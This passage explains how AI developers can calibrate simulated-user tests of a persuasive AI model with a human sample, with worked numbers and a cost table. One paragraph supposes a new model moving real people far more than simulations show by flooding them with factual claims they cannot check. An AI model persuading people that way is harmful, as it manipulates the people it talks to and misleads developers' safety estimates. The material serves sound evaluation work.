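Another way to value a model's predictions is by how much human data they could replace. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, define a model's equivalent sample size as the smallest number of people whose data would let an ordinary prediction program predict as well as the model. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of people from a long-running American household survey and compared its answers with those of programs trained on increasing amounts of the survey's data.

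At the 95 percent confidence level, GPT-4 was equivalent to a sample of at least 590 people for predicting who owns a home, at least 41 for who drinks and at least 17 for hourly wages. For smoking, the lower limit was one person, so the study found no evidence that GPT-4's knowledge helped. The exact numbers depend on the program used for comparison. All four outcomes are facts about people's lives rather than responses to an argument.

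An equivalent sample size of 590 means that GPT-4 predicts individuals as well as a program trained on data from 590 people. It does not mean that a researcher can recruit 590 fewer people, because calibration measures how precisely a study estimates an average. If GPT-4 and the program both reached a correlation of only 0.36, GPT-4's predictions would add the equivalent of about 150 people to a study with 1,000 participants.

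### Testing a new AI persuader

To calibrate a test of a new persuader, a developer would start with profiles that represent the population of interest and have the persuader talk to a simulated copy of each. It would then recruit a random sample of people from the same population and have the persuader talk to both them and their simulated copies. The developer would use the difference between the people's responses and their copies' responses to correct the simulated results.

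The human participants have to talk to the model being tested. Suppose last year's model moved simulated targets by 12 points and people by 4, so the correction was −8. This year's model moves simulated targets by 13 points, and the old correction gives an estimate of 5. But if the new model overwhelms its targets with factual claims that simulated targets can check and people can't, it might really move people by 11 points. The model released would then be more than twice as persuasive as the developer believed. Reusing an old correction has the same problem as validate-then-simulate, because both assume that the simulation's error stays the same when the model changes.

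The same problem arises within a study if the developer wants results for particular groups. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and real users of AI customer service agents and warns that simulated users can have demographic biases. A correction calculated from the whole human sample fixes the overall average, but the estimate for people over 70 could still be wrong unless the sample includes enough of them.

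Rare harms are another difficulty. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the unweighted method, calculates that for an outcome seen in 10 percent of people, a model must be wrong in fewer than about 9.5 percent of cases to improve precision. A simulation in which nobody is harmed would be wrong in 10 percent of cases, so it would not improve precision, but the calibrated estimate would still count the people harmed in the human sample.

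Adding more simulated responses cannot make up for a very small human sample. If belief shifts have an SD of 20 points and simulated and human shifts correlate at r = 0.36, an estimate based on 50 people has a margin of error of about ±5 points, even with a million simulated conversations. That is too imprecise to tell a shift of 4 points from one of 8.

### A small budget

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to know the average belief shift after a conversation with its new model, as precisely as if it had tested 1,000 people. Each human participant costs $6 and each simulated conversation costs 5 cents. The developer simulates every human participant, plus 3,000 other people from the population.

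| Correlation r | People needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 1,000 | $6,000 |
| 0.20 | 970 | $6,019 |
| 0.36 | 901 | $5,601 |
| 0.50 | 803 | $5,008 |
| 0.70 | 591 | $3,726 |

At a correlation of 0.2, calibration costs slightly more than recruiting everyone. At 0.36, which is close to the better results in practice, it saves about 7 percent. At that correlation, simulating 10,000 people instead of 3,000 would only reduce the number of human participants from 901 to 881, and the extra conversations would cost more than recruiting 20 fewer people would save.

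The developer also has to guess r if it sets the sample size before recruiting anyone. If it expects 0.5 and recruits 803 people, but r turns out to be 0.2, the estimate will be only as precise as one from about 829 people with no simulated responses. A safer plan is to recruit 200 people first, calculate r from their answers, and then decide how many more to recruit.
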